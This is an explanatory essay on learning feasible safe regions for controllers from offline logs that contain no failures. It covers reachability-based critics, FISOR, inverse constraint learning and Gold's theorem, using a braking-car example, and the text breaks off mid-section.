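# Learning a safe region from logged data that never reaches the safety boundary

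## Background: feasible regions and learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller observes a state (for a car, its position and speed), takes an action (brake, hold the speed) and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the result is. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot act and must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded transitions, each containing a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The behaviour policy is the one followed by the person or older controller that produced the recording. The states and actions it visits with non-negligible probability make up the data support, and anything else is out-of-distribution.

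The safe version of the problem adds a rule the system must keep, expressed as a constraint function h that is positive in states that break the rule and zero or negative in all others. Often the log records only a cost label for each step, 1 if the rule was broken and 0 otherwise. Much of the literature requires the expected total cost over a run to stay below some limit. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call this a soft constraint and contrast it with a hard one, which requires h to stay at or below zero at every step. A soft constraint is enough for a warehouse robot that may bump a shelf now and then, but not for a car near a pedestrian.

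### Three kinds of state

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall. Its state consists of its distance d to the wall in metres and its speed v. It must not pass the wall, so h = −d. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². A car that slows at a constant rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 10 m at 10 m/s under full braking. The drivers who produced the log brake at only 2 m/s² and need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the log contains no states at that speed closer to the wall than 25 m.

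The boundary that matters is the curve d = v²/(2 × 5). On the near side of it the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does, even though it has not hit anything yet. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe-but-infeasible. A feasible state is one from which some policy can keep the rule forever, and the feasible region is the set of all of them. For a car travelling at 10 m/s:

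| Distance to the wall | h | Feasibility value V_h (explained below) | Kind of state | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | −25 | −15 | feasible | yes |
| 12 m | −12 | −2 | feasible | no |
| 6 m | −6 | +4 | safe-but-infeasible | no |
| 1 m past the wall | +1 | +11 | unsafe | no |

A controller that checks the rule only a few steps ahead will miss the case in the third row. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on nearly the same car, with brakes of 10 m/s² and time steps of 0.1 s. Their planner minimised braking effort while requiring the distance to stay non-negative for the next few steps. With a short look-ahead, it accepted some states from which a collision was already certain, and crashed from others where more cautious braking would have stopped the car in time. With a look-ahead of ten steps, or one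 second, its region nearly matched the true one. A faster car or weaker brakes would need a longer look-ahead, and in most systems nobody knows in advance how long is enough.

### The feasibility value

To avoid choosing a look-ahead, one can score a state by the worst thing that will ever happen after it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a policy at a state as the largest h anywhere on the trajectory that follows. The feasibility value V_h is the smallest such number that any policy can achieve:

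V_h(s) = min over policies of the max over time of h(s_t), starting from s.

If V_h is zero or less, some policy keeps even the worst moment on the right side of the rule, and the state is feasible. If V_h is positive, every policy breaks the rule sooner or later. For the car the best policy is full braking from the first instant, the worst moment comes when the car stops, and the formula reduces to V_h = v²/10 − d. (The arithmetic lets the car roll on past the wall, so a value of +4 means that it would overrun by 4 m.)

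The same definition applies to a single policy, whose feasible region is never larger than the car's. If the gentle drivers are 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s and keep braking at 2 m/s², they overrun by 13 m. That state is therefore infeasible for them, although the car could stop in time by braking harder. Learning the largest region means inferring what the best driver could do from records of drivers who never braked hard.

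The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes the states from which no choice of control can guarantee that a system avoids failure. The classical form includes an adversary, such as a gust of wind, and assumes the worst disturbance within given bounds. It solves a partial differential equation for a value function over a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of the grid method at about six dimensions. The grid method also needs a model of how the system moves. Learning methods try to avoid both limits by estimating the value function from sampled transitions, usually without the adversary.

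They can do so because the value obeys a recursion. The worst moment of a trajectory is either now or later, so V_h(s) is the larger of h(s) and the V_h of the next state under the best available action. If h is positive at one state, a positive V_h therefore propagates backwards through the states that lead there, until it reaches a state with an action that avoids this outcome.

As a learning rule, though, this recursion has a defect. Suppose the learner starts from the guess that V_h is 100 everywhere, a number above every h. The larger of h(s) and 100 is 100, so the guess satisfies the equation perfectly and no amount of updating will correct it. In technical terms the update is not a contraction (a map that always brings two different guesses closer together), as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes of the undiscounted infinite-horizon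 form. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, repaired it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Zheng and colleagues use the repaired version offline and call it the feasible Bellman operator:

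Q_h(s,a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a′ of Q_h(s′,a′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows s after action a, and Q_h(s,a) is the feasibility value of taking a first and behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The minimum over next actions a′ gives the value of the best recovery still available at s′. The maximum keeps the worse of the present and that best future. The leading term mixes in a little of the present state's h, so the constant guess of 100 no longer satisfies the equation, and each update pulls it down towards h. *λ-Reachability* (2026), a paper on safety for humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

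That reading also explains why discounting shifts the boundary. A crash counts for less if the episode might end first. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 9.5 m from the wall, so that full braking overruns by half a metre. With steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99, the exact solution of the discounted equation is about −0.19, which is on the feasible side. Even with perfect data and no approximation error, the learned boundary would be near 9.3 m, while the true one is 10 m. At γ = 0.999 the gap shrinks to about 7 cm. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026), which builds the same kind of operator for evasive manoeuvres, relies on the discounted equation converging to the original as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) objects that some discounted formulations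 obtain contraction by changing what the value means. The objection has some force for a system that runs at many steps per second, since a fixed γ then covers less real time.

In offline learning, the minimum over a′ includes actions that were never logged, and the network has to extrapolate their values. Zheng and colleagues therefore use expectile regression, an asymmetric least-squares fit, to approximate the minimum over logged actions without querying the others. Even then, the operator can pass a positive value backwards only if h is positive somewhere in the data.

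### Why not add up the cost?

The more familiar safety critic is a network trained to predict future harm in the same way as an ordinary value function. It estimates V_c, the expected discounted sum of cost labels that a policy will collect from a state, using V_c(s) = c(s) + γ V_c(s′), where the last term is averaged over possible next states. This approach reuses standard methods for learning value functions and needs only a label of 0 or 1, not a graded h.

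A limit on expected cost has two weaknesses for enforcing a hard rule. Yu and colleagues object that it averages over time. A car must keep its distance from others at every moment, and a good average distance over the trip does not prevent a collision in a single step. The limit also averages across trips. If one run in a hundred ends in a crash, and each crash has a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted cost is 0.01, well within a limit of 0.05.

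Setting the limit to zero fixes this in theory, but small network errors then misclassify feasible states. The smallest achievable V_c is zero at feasible states and positive at infeasible ones. Because V_c is never negative, every feasible state lies at the bottom of its range. A network that outputs 0.003 where the true value is 0 therefore misclassifies a feasible state as infeasible, and networks make errors of that size everywhere. V_h crosses zero in the middle of its range, so errors matter only close to the boundary. At 25 m and 10 m/s, for example, V_h is −15, and an error of a metre does not change the classification.

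Zheng and colleagues compared the two critics by swapping one for the other inside their method, FISOR, on eight simulated tasks. Reward fell on all eight when the summed-cost critic was used to estimate the region. In a task where a car robot runs along a track, normalised reward dropped from 0.73 to −0.33. Safety did not improve either, as cost exceeded the permitted limit on two of the tasks, whereas the original FISOR had stayed within it on all eight. They attribute the drop in reward to the estimated infeasible region being much too large. This was the developers' own test of their method. The logs also contained many violations, so the comparison shows how the two critics behave when the data are informative.

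Summed cost is still useful in infeasible states. There, V_h measures only how severe the worst violation will be, while the sum also reflects how often and for how long the rule is broken. For that reason, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the agent minimise summed cost in infeasible states and return to the feasible region if it can.

Several methods split the two regions this way, which is why the position of the boundary matters so much. In FISOR, when V_h is at or below zero, the policy seeks reward, choosing among actions whose Q_h is also at or below zero. When V_h is positive, the policy ignores reward and reduces the expected violation. When Zheng and colleagues switched off this second mode, normalised cost rose on all six tasks they tried, in one case from 0.33 to 5.46. If an infeasible state is classified as feasible (falsely safe),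 the car therefore seeks speed when it should be braking as hard as it can. If a feasible state is classified as infeasible (falsely unsafe), the car makes an unnecessary emergency stop.

### Why real logs stop short of the boundary

Simulated benchmarks can include many safety violations because failures in simulation do no harm. For an illustrative navigation task, Zheng and colleagues collected half of their 100,000 samples with a randomly initialised policy, which runs into hazards. Xue and colleagues point out that in real driving and robot manipulation, collecting many unsafe samples would damage the machine or its surroundings, so datasets contain few violations or none.

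Careful operation keeps some data near the safety boundary out of the log. An experienced driver brakes early for comfort and to leave a margin for surprises, and nobody has asked the driver to find the car's limits. Intervention keeps out more. Xue and colleagues note that when a robot approaches an obstacle during data collection, an operator stops it. The recording then ends in a state that breaks no rule, though the robot's momentum would soon have caused a collision, and the last step looks like any other safe step. Both habits are good practice, but the better an organisation is at them, the less data it records near the boundary.

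The gentle drivers' log lacks two kinds of data. It has no step that breaks the rule, so the cost labels don't mark where the wall is. It also has no hard braking or fast approaches at close range, so the transitions don't record how the car would move in those situations. The feasibility value depends on both, because the operator needs a positive h to start from and the correct next states to propagate it back to earlier states.

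## What logs without failures leave undetermined

Several physical situations could have produced the gentle drivers' log, and each has a different feasible region. No learner can tell from the log alone which situation is real.

### One log, several worlds

Suppose each logged step records the car's distance d from a fixed mark on the road, its speed, its braking, and a cost label, which is 0 at every step. In each of the worlds below, the drivers approach the mark, brake at 2 m/s², and stop just short of it.

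| World | At the mark | Hardest braking available | Feasible at 10 m/s | State at 12 m | State at 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm brakes | a wall | 5 m/s² | from 10 m outwards | feasible | infeasible |
| Fading brakes | a wall | 2 m/s² | from 25 m outwards | infeasible | infeasible |
| Open road | nothing | 5 m/s² | everywhere | feasible | feasible |

In the fading-brakes world, the brakes overheat when a driver tries to brake harder than 2 m/s², so the car can never brake harder than the log shows. On the open road, the drivers stop at the mark because they park there.

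1. Trips begin in the same way in all three worlds, and the drivers choose their braking in the same way.
2. Every action the drivers choose has the same effect in all three worlds, because nobody brakes harder than 2 m/s² or passes the mark. The next states and the cost labels agree, so any given log is exactly as likely in one world as in another.
3. A learner is a procedure that turns a log into a region. From the same log it returns the same region.
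4. If that region includes the state at 12 m, it is wrong in the fading-brakes world. If it excludes the state, it is wrong in the firm-brakes world.

Randomness in the learner, such as a neural network's random starting weights, does not help. If the learner classifies the 12 m state as feasible with probability q, it errs with probability q when the brakes fade and 1 − q when they hold, so its error probability is at least one half in one of the two cases. This bound does not depend on the size of the log, so ten million more trips by the same drivers would not lower it.

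Intermediate braking limits give intermediate boundaries, such as 12.5 m for 4 m/s² and about 16.7 m for 3 m/s². Every boundary from 10 m to 25 m therefore fits the log, and so does having no boundary. Even the 10 m lower limit depends on outside knowledge that no car of this type brakes harder than 5 m/s². If the log recorded a graded h and the learner were given that h = −d, the learner could infer where the wall is, but still nothing about the brakes.

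In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used a 5 × 5 grid in which a U-shaped group of cells is unsafe. They counted the ways to mark every cell safe or unsafe, which number 2²⁵, or about 34 million. One safe path across the grid leaves 262,144 of these markings possible, and four safe paths leave 256. The four paths show that the 17 cells they cross are safe, but each of the other eight could be safe or unsafe, whatever its neighbours are. This leaves 2⁸ = 256 markings, including one with no unsafe cells.

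Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, where they note that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) avoids choosing, and counts a state as guaranteed safe, or guaranteed unsafe, only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations agrees on it. By that standard, the states from which the gentle drivers stopped are guaranteed safe, and at 10 m/s everything nearer than 25 m stays undetermined. A learner that returns a definite boundary there has either added an assumption, such as that safety varies smoothly under known dynamics, or taken the boundary from a written rule.

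### Why held-out data cannot expose the error

The usual way to check a learned classifier is to train it on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Here every held-out state is feasible, so a classifier that accepts every state scores 100 per cent, as do classifiers with boundaries at 10 m and 25 m. The most important measure, the share of infeasible states that the classifier wrongly accepts, cannot be calculated because the held-out data contain no infeasible states.

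Held-out data from these logs can show only one kind of mistake, a region so small that it excludes states the drivers used. Tuning on this data therefore tends to make the region less safe. Suppose a network rejects a few logged states because their scores are slightly above zero. Raising the threshold to admit them improves the validation score, and raising it further never lowers that score, because the held-out data contains no unsafe states. Choosing the threshold by validation score will therefore tend to make the region more permissive.

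A dynamics model, which learns to predict the next state, has the same limitation. Its held-out error measures how well it predicts braking at 2 m/s², so the error is the same whether the brakes hold at 5 m/s² or fade.

Researchers can check the safe regions they learn because they run their experiments in simulators, where they know the true region. Chou and colleagues compared their learned cells with the true ones. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, computed a reference set for a vehicle with a three-dimensional state, using a numerical solver on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 points. An organisation that has only its own log has no such reference to compare against.

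### What zero failures do bound

A log with no failures can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5 per cent or more is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 episodes without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

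The bound applies to the drivers and roads that produced the episodes, with an operator ready to step in, and not to a policy trained on the log. In the fading-brakes world, the gentle drivers never crash and their log of 10,000 clean trips is accurate, but a learned policy that waits until 12 m to brake crashes every time.

Reweighting the logs cannot turn a bound for the logging policy into a bound for a new policy. Importance sampling estimates a new policy's results by giving more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often. When every logged cost is zero, the estimated cost is zero for any new policy, and the logs contain no outcomes to weight for actions that nobody took.

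Independence is a strong assumption even for the drivers themselves. Ten thousand trips by one driver on a dry road are far more alike than ten thousand trips by different drivers in all weathers, and the time steps within one trip are even less independent. Treating two million time steps as two million trials would make the bound look 200 times tighter than it is.

### Learning a rule from positive examples

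Inferring a boundary from examples on only one side of it is a classic problem in the theory of language learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner who hears only correct sentences can work out which language they come from. His abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes a text, which lists every sentence of the language in some order, from an informant, which also identifies strings outside the language. The learner guesses the language after each sentence and succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again.

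*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) states the theorem without reference to grammar, so it also applies to the car. No learner can identify from positive examples every set in a collection made up of an infinite chain of ever larger sets and their union. For the car at 10 m/s, the chain could be the candidate regions that begin at 10 + 15/n metres for n = 1, 2, 3, ... (25 m, 17.5 m, 15 m, 13.75 m, ...). Their union is the region that holds every distance greater than 10 m. Distances are taken to be rational numbers of metres, so that a stream of examples can list them all.

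For any given learner, the proof constructs a data stream on which that learner fails. A teacher shows distances from 25 m outwards until the learner settles on the 25 m region, then adds distances down to 17.5 m until it settles on that region, and continues along the chain. If the learner keeps changing its guess forever, the stream is a valid one for the limiting region, which the learner has failed to identify. If the learner stays at one region in the chain after the teacher has moved on to the next, it never identifies the next one. If it guesses the limiting region early, the teacher shows only distances from the current, smaller region from then on, so the learner's guess is too large and no example can correct it.

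Johnson points out that the theorem covers every possible learner, including one that prefers simple hypotheses or, as a common reply suggests, concludes that a kind of sentence is incorrect because it has never heard one. Explicit negative examples remove the obstacle, because a learner can then guess the limiting region until the first counterexample arrives. One failed stop from 12 m under full braking would eliminate every candidate region that includes 12 m.

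Gold's learner needs either such counterexamples or a collection of candidates without the troublesome chain. It also needs a complete stream, in which every member of the true set eventually appears. If distances come in whole centimetres, only 1,501 boundaries are possible from 10 m to 25 m, and a learner that always returns the smallest region containing the examples will eventually succeed if the stream is complete. The drivers' log is incomplete because at 10 m/s it would never include 12 m, however long it ran, and in this respect the safety learner's problem is harder than the one Gold proved unsolvable.

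Johnson doubts that the theorem matters much for children. Under the theorem, a learner must succeed on every possible stream, however contrived, and has no deadline, while real children hear ordinary speech and learn in a few years. This objection doesn't apply to logged driving, because careful driving produces just such awkward streams. Johnson also notes that a deadline makes failure much easier to prove. If the learner must be right by the nth example, two overlapping languages are enough, since the first n examples can come from the part they share. The argument from the firm and fading brakes is the same, with regions in place of languages.

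One-class classification is the practical version of the task. The learner receives examples of one class and draws a boundary around them, for instance by estimating how densely the data lie and rejecting any point below a threshold. It works only if unsafe states lie where examples are sparse and safe states lie where they are plentiful. Somebody must also choose the threshold, and nobody can tell from the data how many unsafe states a given choice would admit. On the gentle drivers' log, the method puts the boundary near 25 m, which is right if the brakes fade and 15 m too cautious if they hold. It learns the data support, which reflects the drivers' habits as much as the car's limits.

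In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a safe set from expert trajectories without safety labels. They explicitly assume that expert data is safe, that the learner's own data is unsafe, and that a small ball of safe states surrounds every state the expert visited. They report that their method copes with obstacles absent from the expert data, including a wall added to the maze only at test time. But their learner moves through a walled maze during training and so collects its own examples of behavior the expert avoided, which a learner with a fixed log cannot do.

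### Reading a prohibition from reward left untaken

The three-worlds argument assumed that the drivers behave the same whether or not there is a wall. But people usually have reasons for what they do, so a driver who takes a long detour around an apparently empty stretch of road gives some evidence that it is not empty. Inverse constraint learning uses this kind of evidence. It takes the demonstrator's reward as known and looks for a prohibition that would explain why the demonstrator did not collect more of it.

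Kim and colleagues set this up as a game between two players. One trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint, and the other revises the guess to penalise that policy as heavily as it can relative to the expert. If the policy finds a high-reward route that the expert never used, the next constraint penalises that route. The players alternate until the policy is about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much reward.

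In the braking example, suppose the learner knows that the brakes reach 5 m/s² but not what the drivers are avoiding. The drivers must come to rest at the mark. If they care only about time, their best plan from 25 m is to hold 10 m/s for 15 m and then brake fully, which takes 3.5 s. They brake gently instead, which takes 5 s. A learner that assumes they care only about time infers that they give up 1.5 s on every trip to avoid something, and concludes that being 12 m away at 10 m/s is forbidden. If the drivers simply like a smooth ride, that conclusion is false. A learner that knows about this preference avoids the mistake, but gentle braking is then already the best plan, so it learns nothing about whether being 12 m away at 10 m/s is forbidden.

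The inference is therefore only as accurate as the reward it assumes. Chou and colleagues, whose method samples trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstrated one and marks them unsafe, tested it on people steering a car in a driving simulator. Since people do not drive optimally, they treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90 per cent of the human path's. Between 90 and 100 per cent, the probability they assigned to a path being unsafe fell as its cost rose. The error was the highest of all their experiments, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

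With a correct reward and optimal demonstrators, the gain can be large. In the 5 × 5 grid, adding the inferred unsafe paths cut the 256 remaining possibilities to 3. Further demonstrations cannot distinguish these three, because no task offers a shortcut through just one of the two cells still in doubt. Similarly, if the objective is to minimize path length, a demonstrator who drives straight past a hazard gives no evidence of it, because no shorter path exists. Chou and colleagues also proved that the states the method can guarantee to be unsafe all lie in the outermost shell of the forbidden set, no thicker than the distance the system covers in one time step. An agent cannot reach the interior without entering the shell, so failing to identify the interior as unsafe does little harm. Gaps in the shell do more harm, and they appear wherever no demonstrator could have gained reward by cutting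 through.

Demonstrations of a single task are especially weak evidence about the constraint. Kim and colleagues observe that a policy with some built-in randomness eventually reaches every reachable state, so the constraint player does best by forbidding everything the expert did not visit, whether or not it is dangerous, which is one-class classification again. They instead pool several tasks that share one constraint. In a simulated maze with ten start-and-goal tasks, a constraint learned from one task contained spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. Training one network on all ten tasks approximately recovered the real walls, while training ten networks and combining their outputs did not.

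Kim and colleagues show that recovering the constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, each optimal for its own reward and limited by the constraint. A coarse version of the car with 100 distances, 50 speeds and 10 levels of braking would need 50,000 policies. The researchers regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and prove the weaker result that, given enough tasks, the learned constraint keeps a policy nearly as safe as the expert on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The guarantee does not cover tasks from a different distribution, such as a new kind of errand.

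Inverse constraint learning also addresses only one of the two gaps in the log, the missing cost labels. The methods above take the system's dynamics as known or train their policies in a simulator, so they give the learner no information about how the brakes behave at 5 m/s².

### Doomed states and failed states

Qadri and colleagues argue that, even with ideal demonstrators, the method recovers the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the rule itself, "do not hit the wall". This set is everything outside the feasible region, and control theorists call it the backward reachable tube.

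Their argument begins with two experts who have the same objective but different constraints. One must avoid the failure set, and the other must avoid the larger set of doomed states, from which failure is inevitable. An expert who never fails never enters a doomed state, and an expert who avoids all doomed states never fails, because the doomed set includes every failed state. The two experts therefore have the same optimal policies, and no number of safe demonstrations can show which constraint an expert was following.

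Qadri and colleagues show which set the method returns under ideal conditions. The learner has no constraint and enough randomness to visit every state, and the method fits a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier scores each state by the logarithm of the ratio of the learner's visiting frequency to the expert's. This score is infinite where the expert never goes, so if the expert visits every state except the doomed ones, the infinite scores mark exactly the doomed set. For the car at 10 m/s, the recovered boundary is 10 m from the wall, on the curve where V_h is zero.

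A learner of a feasible region wants exactly the doomed set, so this result helps. But its coverage condition requires demonstrators who sometimes brake at the last possible moment, which gentle drivers never do. On a log of gentle driving, the ratio is infinite at every state nearer than 25 m, and the same classifier puts the boundary at 25 m. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and they pool tasks to approach it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds a safety filter on the same result. It notes that the method forbids safe states that the learner's policy would visit but the expert did not. Across four simulated systems, its filters performed comparably to ones trained on true safety labels. However, Yang and Sibai generated the demonstrations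 by applying a correct safety filter to a controller that the learner also knew, so that controller and the safety constraint together explained almost everything the expert did.

Qadri and colleagues simulated a vehicle, described by its position and heading, steering around a circular obstacle. They trained experts on about 200 start-and-goal pairs, once with strong controls and once with weak ones, and compared the inferred constraints with the doomed sets from the numerical solver. The constraints looked similar to the doomed sets for both vehicles, and the doomed set was larger for the vehicle with weak controls. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to regions the experts covered sparsely. With strong controls, the doomed set barely extends beyond the obstacle. They suggest this is why earlier work on agile systems seemed to show that the method recovers the obstacle itself.

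Observers can infer only some prohibitions from compliant behavior. Kim and colleagues motivate their work with a guest in a kitchen who knows, without being told, not to break the plates. Someone watching the guest can detect a prohibition only when the guest gives up a better option to obey it. If the guest never had a reason to open a certain cupboard, the observer cannot tell whether it was off limits. Any prohibition the observer does detect also reflects the guest's abilities, since a steady-handed person can safely stack plates in ways that a clumsy robot could not.

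The mixture matters once the vehicle changes. Suppose skilled drivers of the firm-braked car have covered everything down to 10 m, and someone applies the resulting region to a truck that brakes at 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 m to stop. The region marks 12 m as feasible, and the truck overruns by 8 m. Qadri and colleagues consider a more careful transfer, where a planner looks for a truck policy that never enters the car's doomed set. That policy is safe, though it may be more cautious than necessary. Conversely, a region learned from the truck excludes 10 m of road that the car could use. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations on systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every inferred set forbids, which should approximate the failure set itself. They leave this for future work, and it would need demonstrators who drive each vehicle close to its limits.

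## How a region becomes falsely safe

The gentle drivers' log doesn't determine the boundary, but a safety critic trained on it still outputs a number for every state. When every label is safe, the feasible Bellman operator gives the same number everywhere, so the critic classifies every state as feasible, including the one 6 m from the wall at 10 m/s.

### When every label is the same

A graded h is often unavailable, as Xue and colleagues note, so learners build h from the cost label. A step that follows the rule gets a fixed value h_min, at or below zero, and a step that breaks it gets a fixed positive value. Zheng and colleagues use −1 and 25. The gentle drivers never break the rule, so every step in their log gets −1.

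Now try the guess that Q_h equals h_min for every state and action. The right-hand side of the operator becomes

(1 − γ) h_min + γ max{h_min, h_min} = h_min

The update leaves the guess unchanged, so the guess is a solution, and it is the only one. If the learner's largest starting value exceeds h_min by e, the max term exceeds h_min by at most e, and the factor γ shrinks that excess to at most γe. After n updates the excess is at most γⁿe. With γ = 0.99 and h_min = −1, a learner that starts from 0 everywhere and updates exactly is within 0.01 of −1 after 500 updates. A single update removes any values below h_min, because the max replaces them with h_min.

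Discounting rules out the other constants, such as the guess of 100, and leaves only the solution in which everything is feasible. That solution is correct on the open road, but the learner also returns it when there is a wall.

The target is −1 whether a logged car braked or held its speed, so it no longer depends on the next state. The critic therefore learns nothing from the transitions, however many there are. A graded h such as −d would vary along each trip, and the critic would not collapse to a constant in this way.

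The equation sets no condition on states outside the log, so the output there depends on how the network extrapolates. The critic in FISOR, the method of Zheng and colleagues, has two hidden layers of 256 rectified linear units, so its output is piecewise linear. If the output is flat across the logged states, it stays flat beyond them until the next bend, and no term in the training loss would make it rise near a wall. The random starting weights may leave some bends outside the data, but a bend would be in the right place only by chance, and the output would have to climb from −1 to above 0 before any state counted as infeasible. This gap keeps small errors in V_h from making feasible states count as infeasible, but it also keeps small increases from correcting infeasible states that count as feasible.

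### The same collapse with summed cost

A critic that adds up cost labels fails in the same way. If c is 0 at every logged step, the recursion for V_c reduces to V_c(s) = γ V_c(s′). The only bounded solution is zero, so the critic predicts that no policy will ever incur a cost.

Many methods feed this prediction into a Lagrangian, which turns a constrained problem into a reward with a penalty:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of the average of V_r − λ (V_c − l)

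Here V_r is the expected reward, l is the permitted cost, and λ is a multiplier that weights the predicted cost V_c against the reward. During training, λ rises while V_c exceeds l and falls while V_c is below it. If V_c = 0, λ falls to zero and stays there when the limit is positive, and does not change when the limit is zero. Even a large λ would not affect the choice of policy, because the predicted cost is zero for every policy. When the limit is exactly zero, network errors that put V_c slightly above zero can raise λ, but these errors are unrelated to the wall, so the resulting penalty does not steer the car away from it.

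In either case the policy maximises reward alone, subject to whatever the method does to keep it close to the logged behaviour.

### How FISOR acts on the value

The consequence is easy to trace in FISOR, which learns the feasibility value first, then the reward value, and then a policy with both values held fixed. No later stage corrects an error in the feasibility value, so the error reaches the policy.

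The first stage has to keep unlogged actions out of the operator's minimum. Suppose the network assigns −40 to braking at 9 m/s², which the car cannot do. The minimum selects exactly that number, and the states leading there inherit a false promise of rescue. FISOR replaces the minimum with a second network V_h, which it fits to the Q_h values of logged actions by expectile regression. With u = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s), the loss is

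L(u) = |τ − 1(u > 0)| u²

where 1(u > 0) is 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise, and τ lies between 0.5 and 1. Zheng and colleagues call this the reversed form, since the usual one approximates a maximum. At their setting of τ = 0.9, a logged action whose value lies above V_h has a weight of 0.1, and one whose value lies below has a weight of 0.9. The fit therefore settles near the lowest values.

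Suppose that from some state half the logged drivers stopped 10 m short of the wall and the other half overran it by 2 m. An ordinary least-squares fit gives the average, −4. The reversed expectile gives −8.8 at τ = 0.9 and −9.88 at τ = 0.99, close to the −10 of the drivers who stopped short. The state counts as feasible because some logged drivers recovered from it. The second loss fits Q_h(s,a) to (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, so training never uses an unlogged action.

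The last stage copies the logged actions, giving some more weight than others. The reward advantage of an action is A_r = Q_r(s,a) − V_r(s). The corresponding difference for feasibility, A_h = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s), is larger for more dangerous actions.

| Learned values | Weight on the logged action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h ≤ 0 | exp(3 A_r) | favours actions that bring more reward |
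| V_h ≤ 0 and Q_h > 0 | 0 | drops the action |
| V_h > 0 | exp(−5 A_h) | favours actions that reduce the violation |

The policy is a diffusion model, a network that generates an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. When the controller runs, it draws 16 candidate actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

All three safeguards depend on the same critic. If V_h and Q_h are −1 everywhere, every state falls in the first row of the table, the zero weight never applies, and the recovery behaviour in the third row receives no training data. The 16 candidates tie at −1 except for network noise, so the final selection is arbitrary. The method then reduces to reward-weighted copying, an ordinary offline reinforcement-learning method with no safety constraint.

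Suppose the car is rewarded for arriving quickly. Among the logged actions at 26 m, holding speed earns more than braking early, so the policy favours holding. If it starts braking one 0.1 s step late, the car is 24 m from the wall at 10 m/s, a state that never appears in the log. Stopping from there at 2 m/s² needs a metre more than the car has. With a correct critic, the car would brake harder, but this critic outputs −1 at 24 m, 12 m and 6 m.

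### Unseen actions and unseen failures

Expectile regression prevents one source of false safety, which is overrating actions that nobody took, but it can't make up for failures missing from the log. The expectile of identical numbers is that number for any τ, so on the gentle drivers' log the minimum over logged actions comes out as −1, just as a minimum over all actions would. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that their method works without recorded failures, and they define the dataset as containing both safe and unsafe trajectories.

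The FISOR paper acknowledges that the method can enforce Q_h ≤ 0 only at logged states, and that the guarantee extends to the trained policy only if the log covers the states this policy visits. It gives this as one possible reason why some tasks still showed violations. A policy that seeks reward with no effective constraint is especially likely to leave the logged states.

The same division between actions and failures applies to control barrier functions learned offline. In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier function from recorded transitions without a model of the dynamics. Its sign is the reverse of V_h, so positive means safe. The barrier value at a state is the smaller of the state's safety score ℓ and the best barrier value reachable at the next step, and an expectile objective limits that best value to what the logged actions can reach. They use the same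 discounting as Fisac and colleagues and write that it prevents the network from collapsing to uniformly safe or uniformly unsafe solutions.

Discounting rules out the trivial constants that solve the undiscounted equation whatever the labels are, because contraction gives the discounted equation only one solution. But that solution depends on the score ℓ, which the method takes as given, so the method offers little protection when ℓ barely varies. If ℓ comes from a cost label and equals 1 at every logged state, the discounted target is (1 − γ) + γ min{1, B(x′)}, whose only solution is a barrier of 1 everywhere.

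A flat barrier also disables the filter that uses it. At each moment the filter looks for the command closest to the one the main controller proposed, subject to the condition that the barrier does not fall too fast:

rate of change of B + κ(B) ≥ 0

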